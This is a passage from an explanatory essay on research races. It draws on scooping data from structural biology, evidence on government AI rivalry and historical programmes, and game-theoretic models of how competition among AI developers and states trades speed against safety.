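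Structural biologists once had an informal way around this. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it finish without competing. Several teams could compete to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain part, and the winner could take its time over the rest. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

### What it costs to come second

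How hard scientists race should depend on how much they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this loss in a separate study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using the same archive. Scientists upload a finished structure around the time they submit their paper, but the archive keeps it hidden until publication. If two teams both uploaded a structure of the same protein before either was public, neither could have copied the other. Hill and Stein counted these cases as races and found 1,611 between 1999 and 2017.

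In one example, the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University in the Netherlands both solved the structure of the same enzyme in spring 2013. Leiden had collected its data seven months earlier, but Irvine uploaded its structure a week before Leiden did and published two months ahead. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science*, and Leiden's in a much less prominent journal. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

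Hill and Stein found that a beaten team was only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, but nearly 20% less likely to reach a top-ten journal, and its paper received 21% fewer citations. The losing paper still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in Loury's model the winner takes the whole prize. Teams from leading universities won slightly more often, so the outcomes were not entirely random, but Hill and Stein adjusted for such differences.

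Reputation also affected how credit was split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A less prestigious university can therefore expect less credit for winning than it would if reputation didn't matter.

Scientists expect something much harsher. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just submitted a paper.

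| | Scientists' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being beaten | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by the beaten paper | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of losing a race by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16% using the scientists' estimates and 0.6% using the archive's data, a difference of about 25 times. This leaves out the more serious damage to careers. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and newcomers received 34% fewer. A doctoral student has more reason to worry than an established professor, but the typical fear is still far out of proportion to the risk.

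If an exaggerated fear of being scooped drives much of the rushing, a university or journal could reduce it by publishing the real odds. This would cost little and would not make research less competitive. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have gone further and promised not to penalise papers that were narrowly scooped.

### Applying the results to AI

The survey experiment also covered other sciences, with 8,237 complete replies in all. Scientists in every field said they would work faster if they had a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. The survey did not cover computer science, so whether the results apply to AI depends on how similar AI research is to work in the fields surveyed.

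Hill and Stein expect the same pattern wherever researchers agree on which projects matter, lose something by coming second and do better work if they take longer. Much academic AI research meets these conditions. If several groups are trying to beat the best score on a well-known test, they all know what counts as success, and the second group to succeed has less to announce. A team worried about being beaten may decide it doesn't have time to repeat the experiment or check that test questions have not leaked into the training data. The pattern should be weaker for research that opens up a new question, because few rivals will have noticed it. AI researchers also tend to post papers online before review, whereas 80% of the structural biologists in the scooping survey rarely or never did. An AI team is therefore likely to learn of a rival earlier and can change its plans.

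Evidence about university research applies much less directly to frontier models, because companies build nearly all of them and compete for revenue instead of citations. A university that produces more patents per dollar may supply ideas and trained people that companies later use, but neither Aghion and colleagues nor Hill and Stein measured that link. Patents are an especially poor measure for AI, because researchers release many important methods as papers or open code, which a patent count misses. Governments also differ from universities because they can raise new money when they fear a rival, whereas universities mostly compete for existing money.

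The findings on quality are even harder to apply to safety. Potential users can see from a public score that a protein structure is poor, and another laboratory can replace it for about $120,000. AI models have no equally objective safety score, and repeating an experiment couldn't undo a disaster. A loss of 0.4 standard deviations in protein quality therefore can't be converted into a probability of an AI accident, and models of safety choices have to account for the harm from a disaster separately.

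## Whether competition among governments speeds AI

A government that fears a rival can raise new money, sometimes very quickly. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States founded its space agency, NASA, the next year. According to the working paper *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), NASA's budget grew from about $7 billion in 1961 (0.9% of federal spending) to about $51 billion in 1966 (4.4%), in 2021 prices. American astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, meeting the deadline President Kennedy had set eight years earlier. Congress would hardly have paid for this so soon without a Soviet programme to beat.

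Rivalry can lead governments to relax rules as well as spend more. A minister who wants a large data centre has to overcome objections about cost, electricity and planning, which seem less important if the alternative is to fall behind China. The American AI plan of 2025 promised faster permits in the name of winning a race. Private investment may follow. Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment …* that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital from January to October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. She also expects rivalry to keep AI spending high for longer, because governments would come under pressure to support the market if investors lost confidence.

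### Does public money displace private money?

New public money speeds up research only if companies don't cut their own research in response. They might cut it if the government hired the engineers they needed, an effect economists call crowding out. But public money could also pay for a laboratory that makes further private projects worthwhile, or produce ideas that other firms build on, which economists call crowding in.

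In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested which effect is larger, using 23 years of data on 26 industries in OECD countries and a separate set of French firms. A simple comparison would be misleading because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing. They therefore used changes in defence research spending, which depend mostly on wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and multiplied each national change by the share that an industry normally receives. If aerospace usually gets 40% of the money and textiles 1%, an extra $1 billion after an attack predicts an extra $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles, regardless of either industry's commercial prospects.

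One study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry. In American aerospace, about $3.0 billion of public defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Private research also rose in the same industry abroad, so a government that funds research to get ahead may also speed up its rivals.

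The effect on productivity was much smaller. American defence research rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the attacks of 11 September. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this increase raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. They note that they did not compare defence research with civilian research, which might have achieved more for the same money.

Applying the 5% figure to AI would be a mistake. The US government obligated $5.9 billion for AI in 2024, so a 10% increase would be $590 million. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, and a 5% increase in that would be about $14 billion. For the figure to hold, each public dollar would have to attract about $24 of private money, compared with 64 cents in aerospace. Increases in spending also overstate increases in research where skilled people are scarce, because some of the money only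 raises their pay. This could be a serious problem in AI, where companies already pay researchers several times what universities do.

### What the space race sped up

People often cite the space race as a precedent for AI programmes, but its economic record is weaker than its reputation. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in the published version of *Moonshot*, studied manufacturing in large American urban counties from 1947 to 1992. NASA chose its contractors for their promise, so they might have grown without its contracts. To isolate the effect of NASA's spending, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies. Those places received a windfall when the race began, for reasons that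 had little to do with their local economies.

The companies that benefited grew by 35% to 50% in employment, capital and output, but did not become more productive. Neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties gained measurably. Whalley says in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with both economists, that each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 2023 working paper estimated $1.60, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but in both versions the space programme did no better than ordinary government spending.

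The study leaves out the money that went to universities and NASA's own centres, and any benefits outside manufacturing or outside the United States. A programming method that later helped banks, for example, would not appear in it.

Output per dollar also doesn't measure speed. Kantor told the interviewer that the programme combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". On that account, rivalry brought the Moon landing forward by years but did little for technology in general. Government rivalry might likewise bring forward an AI project that people already know roughly how to do, such as a very large training run, but it would help less with a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

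### Inventors after a country's first AI policy

The most direct evidence suggests that AI policies have the opposite effect to the one governments intend. In *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues collected 188 national AI policies from about 40 countries and 1,568,818 AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019. They took American AI patents from a US patent office dataset and counted a foreign filing as AI if its text closely resembled at least one of them. They had a language model assess each policy description ten times and kept the policies it classified as relevant at least seven times.

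The study used difference-in-differences to compare inventors in countries that had adopted their first national AI policy with inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one, or never did. It compared each inventor's output with their own earlier output, so lasting differences in talent don't affect the result.

| Outcome after the first policy | Change relative to comparison group | 95% range |
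|---|---|---|
| AI patents filed per inventor | −9.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Citation-weighted output | −37.6% | −61% to +1% |
| Average citations per patent | −30% | −53% to +5% |

Citation-weighted output is the number of later citations to all the patents an inventor filed in a given year. The ranges in the table are calculated from the study's coefficients and t-statistics. Only the fall in the number of patents is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the much larger fall in citations is less certain. Both falls are relative, because output per inventor rose in both groups but rose less in countries with a policy.

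The decline was largest after policies that provided infrastructure, training and places to collaborate. Governance policies, which include national AI strategies, had no significant effect.

Liu and colleagues think that the policies led inventors to take on riskier projects. In a simplified version of their model, an inventor can do safe work worth w or attempt something radical. The radical project costs c, succeeds with probability p and is worth V if it succeeds. With a government grant of G, the inventor attempts it if:

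pV − c + G ≥ w

Suppose w is 4, c is 1 and V is 10. Without a grant, only inventors with at least a 50% chance of success try the radical project. A grant of 2 lowers the threshold to 30%. If inventors' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average success rate among those who try falls from 75% to 65%. The grant leads to more failed projects but also more breakthroughs.

Some of the patent data fit this account. After a policy, inventors' filings had about 19% fewer close matches among the previous year's patents, which suggests more original work. Original patents took longer to develop and more often received no citations, but they were more likely to be among the most cited. Imperfect selection may have added to the decline. In the United States, government-funded AI patents were more likely than others to reach the top 10% by citations, but no more likely to reach the top 1%.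 Their advantage in the top 10% shrank after 2011.

If the risky-project account is right, the data end too soon to show the benefits. The average AI patent took 971 days to develop, and Canada's and China's plans date from 2017, so inventors there barely had time to finish one project before the end of 2019. The data also predate ChatGPT and the rapid growth of large language models, and much of the progress since then has come from work that companies never patented.

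The date of the American policy is another weakness. Liu and colleagues date it to the National Robotics Initiative of 2011, a research funding programme, although Dutton's survey found that the United States still had no national AI strategy in 2018. The date matters because American inventors are compared with inventors in countries that acted later. If China counts as one of these until 2017, the comparison group includes a country whose AI filings were growing extremely fast and reached about half the world total by 2019. American inventors could have fallen behind China's even if the robotics programme had no effect.

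The national totals have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues estimate that a country's AI patents fell by about 23% relative to the comparison group, and its number of AI inventors fell by 25%. The fall in inventors could therefore account for nearly all of the fall in patents. Liu and colleagues concede that the policy may not have caused the fall in inventors, because countries that were already losing ground were more likely to adopt such a policy.

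The method used to identify AI patents could also exaggerate the drop outside the United States. A very original filing doesn't count as AI if it resembles no American patent and later American inventors ignore it. If a policy encourages unusual projects, some of the failures would be left out of the count.

The study's main limitation here is that it tests the effect of policies, not rivalry. A country may adopt a policy without a rival in mind, or react to a rival in some other way. The comparison would also hide any gain that the two groups share. If American funding leads Korean companies to do more AI research, as Moretti and colleagues' results suggest it might, Korean output rises and American inventors look worse by comparison, even though the world has more AI research. The study gives good reason to doubt that an AI policy quickly raises a country's patent output, but it can't show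 whether competition among governments speeds up AI overall.

### Why two leaders are not enough

Three researchers at Brazilian universities drew a much more confident conclusion from much less evidence. *Pathways to Technological Hegemony*, by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, compares the United States with China to find out what makes a country lead in AI. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, they scored each country yes or no on five conditions: regulatory policy, government investment, private-sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign semiconductors. They concluded that government investment and military integration were decisive.

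They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding conditions that are necessary for an outcome (it never happens without them) or sufficient (it always happens with them). Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 (2⁵) ways, and two countries can show the outcomes of at most two of those combinations. In *Qualitative comparative analysis*, a guide to the method, Mello (2023) puts the minimum at around 12 to 15 cases.

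Because both countries succeeded, the result depends entirely on how the researchers scored them. A condition will look necessary if both countries meet it and unnecessary if only one does. The same procedure would make having nuclear weapons or more than 300 million people look as important as military integration, since both are true of the United States and China. A dynamic private sector was found not to be essential, so at least one of the two countries must have scored "no" on it. That was presumably China, even though it has Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. A different score for one country would have made the private sector look essential.

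A sound test must include countries that met the conditions and failed. Saudi Arabia is a good candidate, since Liu and colleagues put its average annual AI budget at $4.9 billion, second only to the United States, and its developers are not at the frontier. Russia would be another, because its armed forces have pursued AI for years. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how much such cases can matter. She retested the arguments of three respected studies on countries chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time the conclusion changed.

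State investment may still matter a great deal. The Brazilian researchers note that leading American models beat Chinese ones by about 9% on a popular public comparison in early 2024 and by under 2% a year later, and they partly credit state coordination for the change. But DeepSeek, which did much to narrow the gap, grew out of a private hedge fund. We can't tell how much each factor contributed by comparing only two countries.

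### Rivalry among Chinese provinces and cities

China's local governments show more clearly how public rivalry works, because there are many of them and they compete under the same national government. Beijing sets a priority, and provinces and cities compete to meet it with their own subsidies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* describes the same pattern in steel, solar panels, batteries and electric cars.

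Local leaders have personal reasons to take part. The Communist Party appoints and promotes them, and they can distinguish themselves through economic growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012, finding that political connections mattered for rank in the party and growth did not. Officials have a financial motive in any case. Land sales once supplied much of local governments' revenue, and the property slump left a gap. Caixin's *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026) describes local governments that hope AI infrastructure will fill it, and calls this hope a mirage.

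Cities compete for people as well as for data centres. Zhuhai, in the south, offers recent graduates free housing for a year, a 70% cut in rent in the second year and a 50% subsidy in the third. It plans to provide 36,000 homes. Part of Shanghai gives founders rent-free premises for up to three years. These offers may attract some people from abroad or from other careers. But when a graduate chooses Zhuhai over Shenzhen, China has no more AI workers than before, however much the two cities spend.

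Subsidies for using AI are more likely to increase total AI use. Besides helping firms rent computing power, many cities and provinces have issued vouchers since 2024 that help small firms buy access to existing models. A firm that would not otherwise have tried AI can now afford to, whichever city pays.

The main criticism of competition among local governments is that it duplicates investment. If thirty governments build computing centres because the others are doing so, they will probably build too many, and many recent centres have stood partly idle. Xi Jinping also questioned this duplication in July 2025, when he asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that poorer inland cities may struggle to keep paying for subsidies that bring no quick return.

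Defenders of competition among local governments can reply that some waste is unavoidable when moving fast. China's local governments also built too many solar factories, and the surplus drove down prices until China dominated the industry. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80% of world capacity at every stage of making solar panels. Competition among cities also lets a country try several approaches at once when nobody knows which will work.

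The comparison with solar power is limited, though, because a panel from a surplus factory works as well as any other, while ten clusters of 1,000 chips in ten cities can't easily do the work of one cluster of 10,000. Small clusters are still useful for running finished models, which is what most companies need. Local rivalry has therefore probably done more to spread AI through the Chinese economy than to improve the most advanced models.

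### Close rivals and distant ones

Economists have found that competition can encourage some firms to innovate and discourage others. The best-known study is *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and four colleagues. They followed 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring competition by how small profit margins were and innovation by patents, weighted by how often they were cited. Innovation was highest at a fairly high level of competition and lower on either side, which is the inverted U of the title. Innovation rose more steeply with competition in industries where firms had similar technology.

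Their explanation depends on what a firm gains by moving one step forward. The profits below are invented to show the logic.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Profit when level | 4 | 1 |
| Profit when behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from moving ahead, for a level firm | 6 | 9 |
| Gain from drawing level, for a firm behind | 4 | 1 |

Stronger competition mostly hurts firms that are level with their rivals, because they have to undercut each other. They therefore have more to gain from taking the lead, while a firm that is behind has less to gain from catching up, since it would then have to cut prices too. As level firms try harder to get ahead, more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower, which is why innovation eventually falls as competition increases.

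If the same is true of governments, the United States and China will spur each other on when their models are close, and middle powers will give up on the frontier. Much of the evidence fits this prediction, since Chatham House found that most middle powers have chosen narrower goals. But a country far behind the leaders may still be level with other countries. South Korea wants to be third in the world, and its rivals for that place are countries such as Britain and France.

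The prediction could fail because governments want more than profit. A French model that only matches last year's American ones might never make money, but it would protect France if an American company cut off access. Fiercer competition does not reduce that benefit and may increase it. Bego argues that fear of dependence is already pushing more countries to develop their own AI, and that cheaper models that are good enough for most purposes would make this easier. The pattern does not always hold even for firms. Aamir Rafique Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013 and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose.

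### The AI race of the 1980s

Governments have raced to build AI before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop computers that could reason, understand speech and translate between languages. Its engineers intended to use logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and to build new machines that would perform many of these steps at once.

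Rival governments reacted quickly. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Its managers already wanted to expand computing research, and the Japanese threat helped them persuade Congress. Britain started its £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, and the European Community soon started its own programme.

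Rivalry had therefore led governments on three continents to spend more within about two years, as its supporters would predict. The results were disappointing. Japan spent more than 50 billion yen (about $400 million) and produced working parallel machines, but few people outside the project wanted them. Ordinary commercial computers had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic programs no longer offered much advantage. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. DARPA cut its AI funding sharply from 1987, and none of the three military systems came close to its goals, although the work on driverless vehicles led to useful research at Carnegie Mellon University.

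Both governments had also backed the wrong method. Today's AI comes from neural networks, which received only a small part of the money at the time. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their main developers, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on military funding. CIFAR, the Canadian institute that supported him there, later ran the first national AI strategy.

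Money could speed up the space race because NASA's engineers knew in 1961 roughly what a Moon rocket would need. In 1982 nobody knew how to build a machine that understood language, so more money mostly paid for more work on a method that failed. Today's AI developers are somewhere between the two. Money is useful to them because their method improves with more computing power, but nobody can be sure how much further it will improve. If it stops working, a race could again concentrate funds on an approach that researchers ought to be replacing.

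### States and companies

The present contest also differs from the 1980s programmes in that private companies pay for most of it. Large American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego. The US government's AI obligations in 2024 were $5.9 billion, about 2% of that. Even if each public dollar brought in another 64 cents of private money, as in aerospace, the total would be less than $10 billion. Direct public funding can therefore explain very little of the current speed of American AI development.

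Governments have more influence over things that companies can't buy. A company with enough money for a data centre still needs a permit and a connection to the electricity grid, and months of delay in getting them can matter more than a subsidy. Public research and defence contracts also helped create the industry, long before today's companies existed. The state's role is probably larger in China, where public investors supply most new venture capital, but private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still build many of the leading models.

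Rivalry also gives governments a reason to slow each other down. American export controls have kept the best chips out of China, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute regards the resulting shortage as the most important technical limit on Chinese AI. Chinese developers have had to use slower chips or spread training across more of them. The controls may in time lead China to build a stronger chip industry, but so far they have reduced the computing power available to one of the two main competitors. This loss offsets at least part of whatever speed the new budgets and faster permits add.

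Much of the pressure to develop AI quickly would remain without competition among governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers and researchers if the United States and China agreed to stop racing.

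## Mathematical models in which racing lowers safety

Arguments that rivalry makes AI less safe usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better when neither is selfish than when both are. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between testing their systems fully and racing. The payoffs below are invented, and A's are listed first.

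| | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by testing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested.

The table assumes that the developers choose once, at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement. It also leaves out the risk of disaster. Suppose each developer that races has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that reduces both payoffs to zero. Racing against a careful rival is now worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 from testing. But if the rival races, racing is worth 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 and testing only 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. Each developer therefore does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make. With these payoffs, the game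 is a prisoner's dilemma only if each racer's chance of causing a disaster is below 25%. Above 50%, testing is better whatever the rival does.

People who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which game the developers are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own probability of doom. A model from RAND, an American research institute, weighs the gain from moving first against the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The model suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. In other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can adjust their speed over time and sometimes pause.

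### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

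Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is worth almost s − d. Overtaking pays if:

s − d > s(1 − e), which means s > d/e

The leader therefore chooses safety d/e, up to a maximum of 1. With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The other team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing. It values a rival's success half as much as its own, so a 40% chance of the rival's success is worth as much to it as a 20% chance of its own. If e rises to 1 and d stays the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

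In the model, a lead therefore lets the leading team take more precautions, but the same lead allows fewer when there is more enmity between the teams. If two teams are equally capable and there is any enmity between them, neither takes precautions.

### What teams know and how many there are

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ makes capability more important, because dropping all precautions gains a team only one point. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

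| Case | Teams know nothing about capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell where it stands expects little benefit from a small cut in safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes risks whenever the second is close behind. A higher μ makes both situations rarer, but it reduces the chance that every team is weak by more than the chance of a close second. When μ is high, public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability. In the last row, public knowledge helps instead,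 because with enmity at 0.5 a known lead of half a point is enough for complete safety.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because at least one of the five is likely to be capable enough to win without cutting safety.

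### When the better team can lose

In this model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up and made the result of the race uncertain. If one state's score exceeds the other's by k, its chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−mk))

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m becomes very large, the leader always wins, as in the earlier model.

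Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less, because a small cut in safety then improves a state's chances of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. As luck becomes more important, close rivals that know each other's capabilities soon find that cutting corners gains them little, so they become careful again. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

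A race probably becomes more decisive as researchers learn what the technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready, and it was spending heavily to build one. By the same reasoning, a race to train a larger version of an existing AI model is more decisive than Japan's Fifth Generation project was in 1982. Publishing how close each competitor is could therefore be more dangerous now than it was then.

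Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases, which help to clarify their model but do not test it. One case fits the model awkwardly. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In the model, a state that knows it is far behind gives up, but the United States built missiles faster, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. The paper suggests that because Soviet leaders boasted without giving proof, the Americans behaved like a state that thinks it is weak but cannot see how strong its rival is. This is plausible, but the same American belief could have been used to explain the opposite response.

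Two additions to the model make the race more dangerous. In the first, the eventual loser also runs risky tests along the way, so each state benefits less from its own caution and is less cautious. In the second, one state fears disaster more than its rival does, and it cuts its own safety in response to the rival's recklessness.

### When safety research fails to lower risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn about a technology over time, and the one behind may catch up. At the third and highest level of knowledge, a state can use the technology without risk. Before then, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, if it has one, deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

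A safer technology can tempt states to use it too early. In one example, enmity is low and one state is ahead. What the two states do depends on the chance that deploying their most powerful version causes a disaster:

- Below about 17%, both deploy it at once.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits and the leader uses a weaker version. If the two draw level, both deploy their most powerful version.
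- Above about 20%, both wait. If they draw level, they use only the weaker version.

In this example, the overall chance of disaster is about 4% when the risk per attempt is 21%. Neither state ever takes the 21% risk, so all of the 4% comes from the weaker version, which has a 5% risk per attempt. If researchers reduce the 21% risk to 16%, both states deploy immediately and the overall chance rises to about 17%. Researchers would have to reduce the risk per attempt to about 5% to bring the overall chance back to roughly 5%. Moderate progress on safety is worse here than either no progress or a great deal. These figures also assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour open to them.

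This does not make safety research a bad idea in general. Bitter enemies are more willing to deploy a dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. The result matters most when caution currently holds states back.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one, the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When enmity is high, the weaker state gambles if it has a reasonable chance of success with the technology it has. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better, so it takes less risk. The results differ because Armstrong's teams have fixed abilities and race only once, so a team that is behind never has a reason to wait and learn. So neither helping a laggard catch up nor holding it back is always the safer policy.

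The same results hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Even then, a state may take more risk when it has a rival, because it could lose the prize by waiting.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed amount of resources divided among competing firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. In the model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

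Suppose, using invented numbers, that an industry has 100,000 chips. If two firms have 50,000 each and use 60% for speed, each has 20,000 left for safety. If five firms have 20,000 each and use 75% for speed, each has only 5,000 left for safety, and the industry's total for speed rises from 60,000 to 75,000. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita presented an earlier version of the model in *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (2026) at a seminar. In that version, the chance of catastrophe depends on the balance between speed and safety at whichever firm finishes first, so safety work at the other four firms would not make the winner's system safer.

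Adding firms to the race has two opposite effects on each of them. A firm among many has less influence on who wins, which weakens its reason to race. But the extra danger from its own haste matters only if it wins, which is now less likely, so it has less reason to be careful. On balance, the industry moves faster. Countries may also race to stop a rival from winning.

When the number of firms passes a certain point, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on development.

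Giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the danger reverses at the same threshold. With few firms, more computing power can make the outcome safer because each firm has enough for both purposes. A government that limits chips without also considering the number of firms could therefore increase the danger.

Economists do not agree that more competitors always add to the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analysed players who compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In his model, the danger arises when there are at least two players, but each additional player makes them less reckless. Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the model with the opposite result, and the results differ because the models make different assumptions.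 To predict the effect of new firms, a government would need to know whether they divide existing resources, bring their own or only reduce everyone's chance of winning the prize.

### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, puts numbers on the sources of the pressure to race. It covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A month's delay gives safety researchers more time but also costs the lab something. Gan calculates how much the delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it:

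required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan assumes three labs (N = 3), a monthly discount rate of 0.25% (r), and a prize worth half of the industry's value (π = 0.5). The parameter κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets it to 0.075, which gives a lab one year ahead of a rival 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning.

| Source of pressure | Reduction in hazard required per month of delay |
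|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25 percentage points |
| Harm to others: each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50 |
| The contest: a delay hands rivals a better chance of the prize | 7.5 |
| Total | 8.25 |

A common rule that slowed all three labs together would need a reduction of only 0.25 points, because it would take the whole hazard into account and would not change who wins. In the model, racing labs use half their compute for research to make AI more capable, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they use 0.06% of their compute for this research, take 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

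The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the half share of compute is an assumption. Gan then chose the value of κ that would make labs race at that speed. The contest's 7.5 points are therefore not measured directly, but are whatever the other two pressures don't explain.

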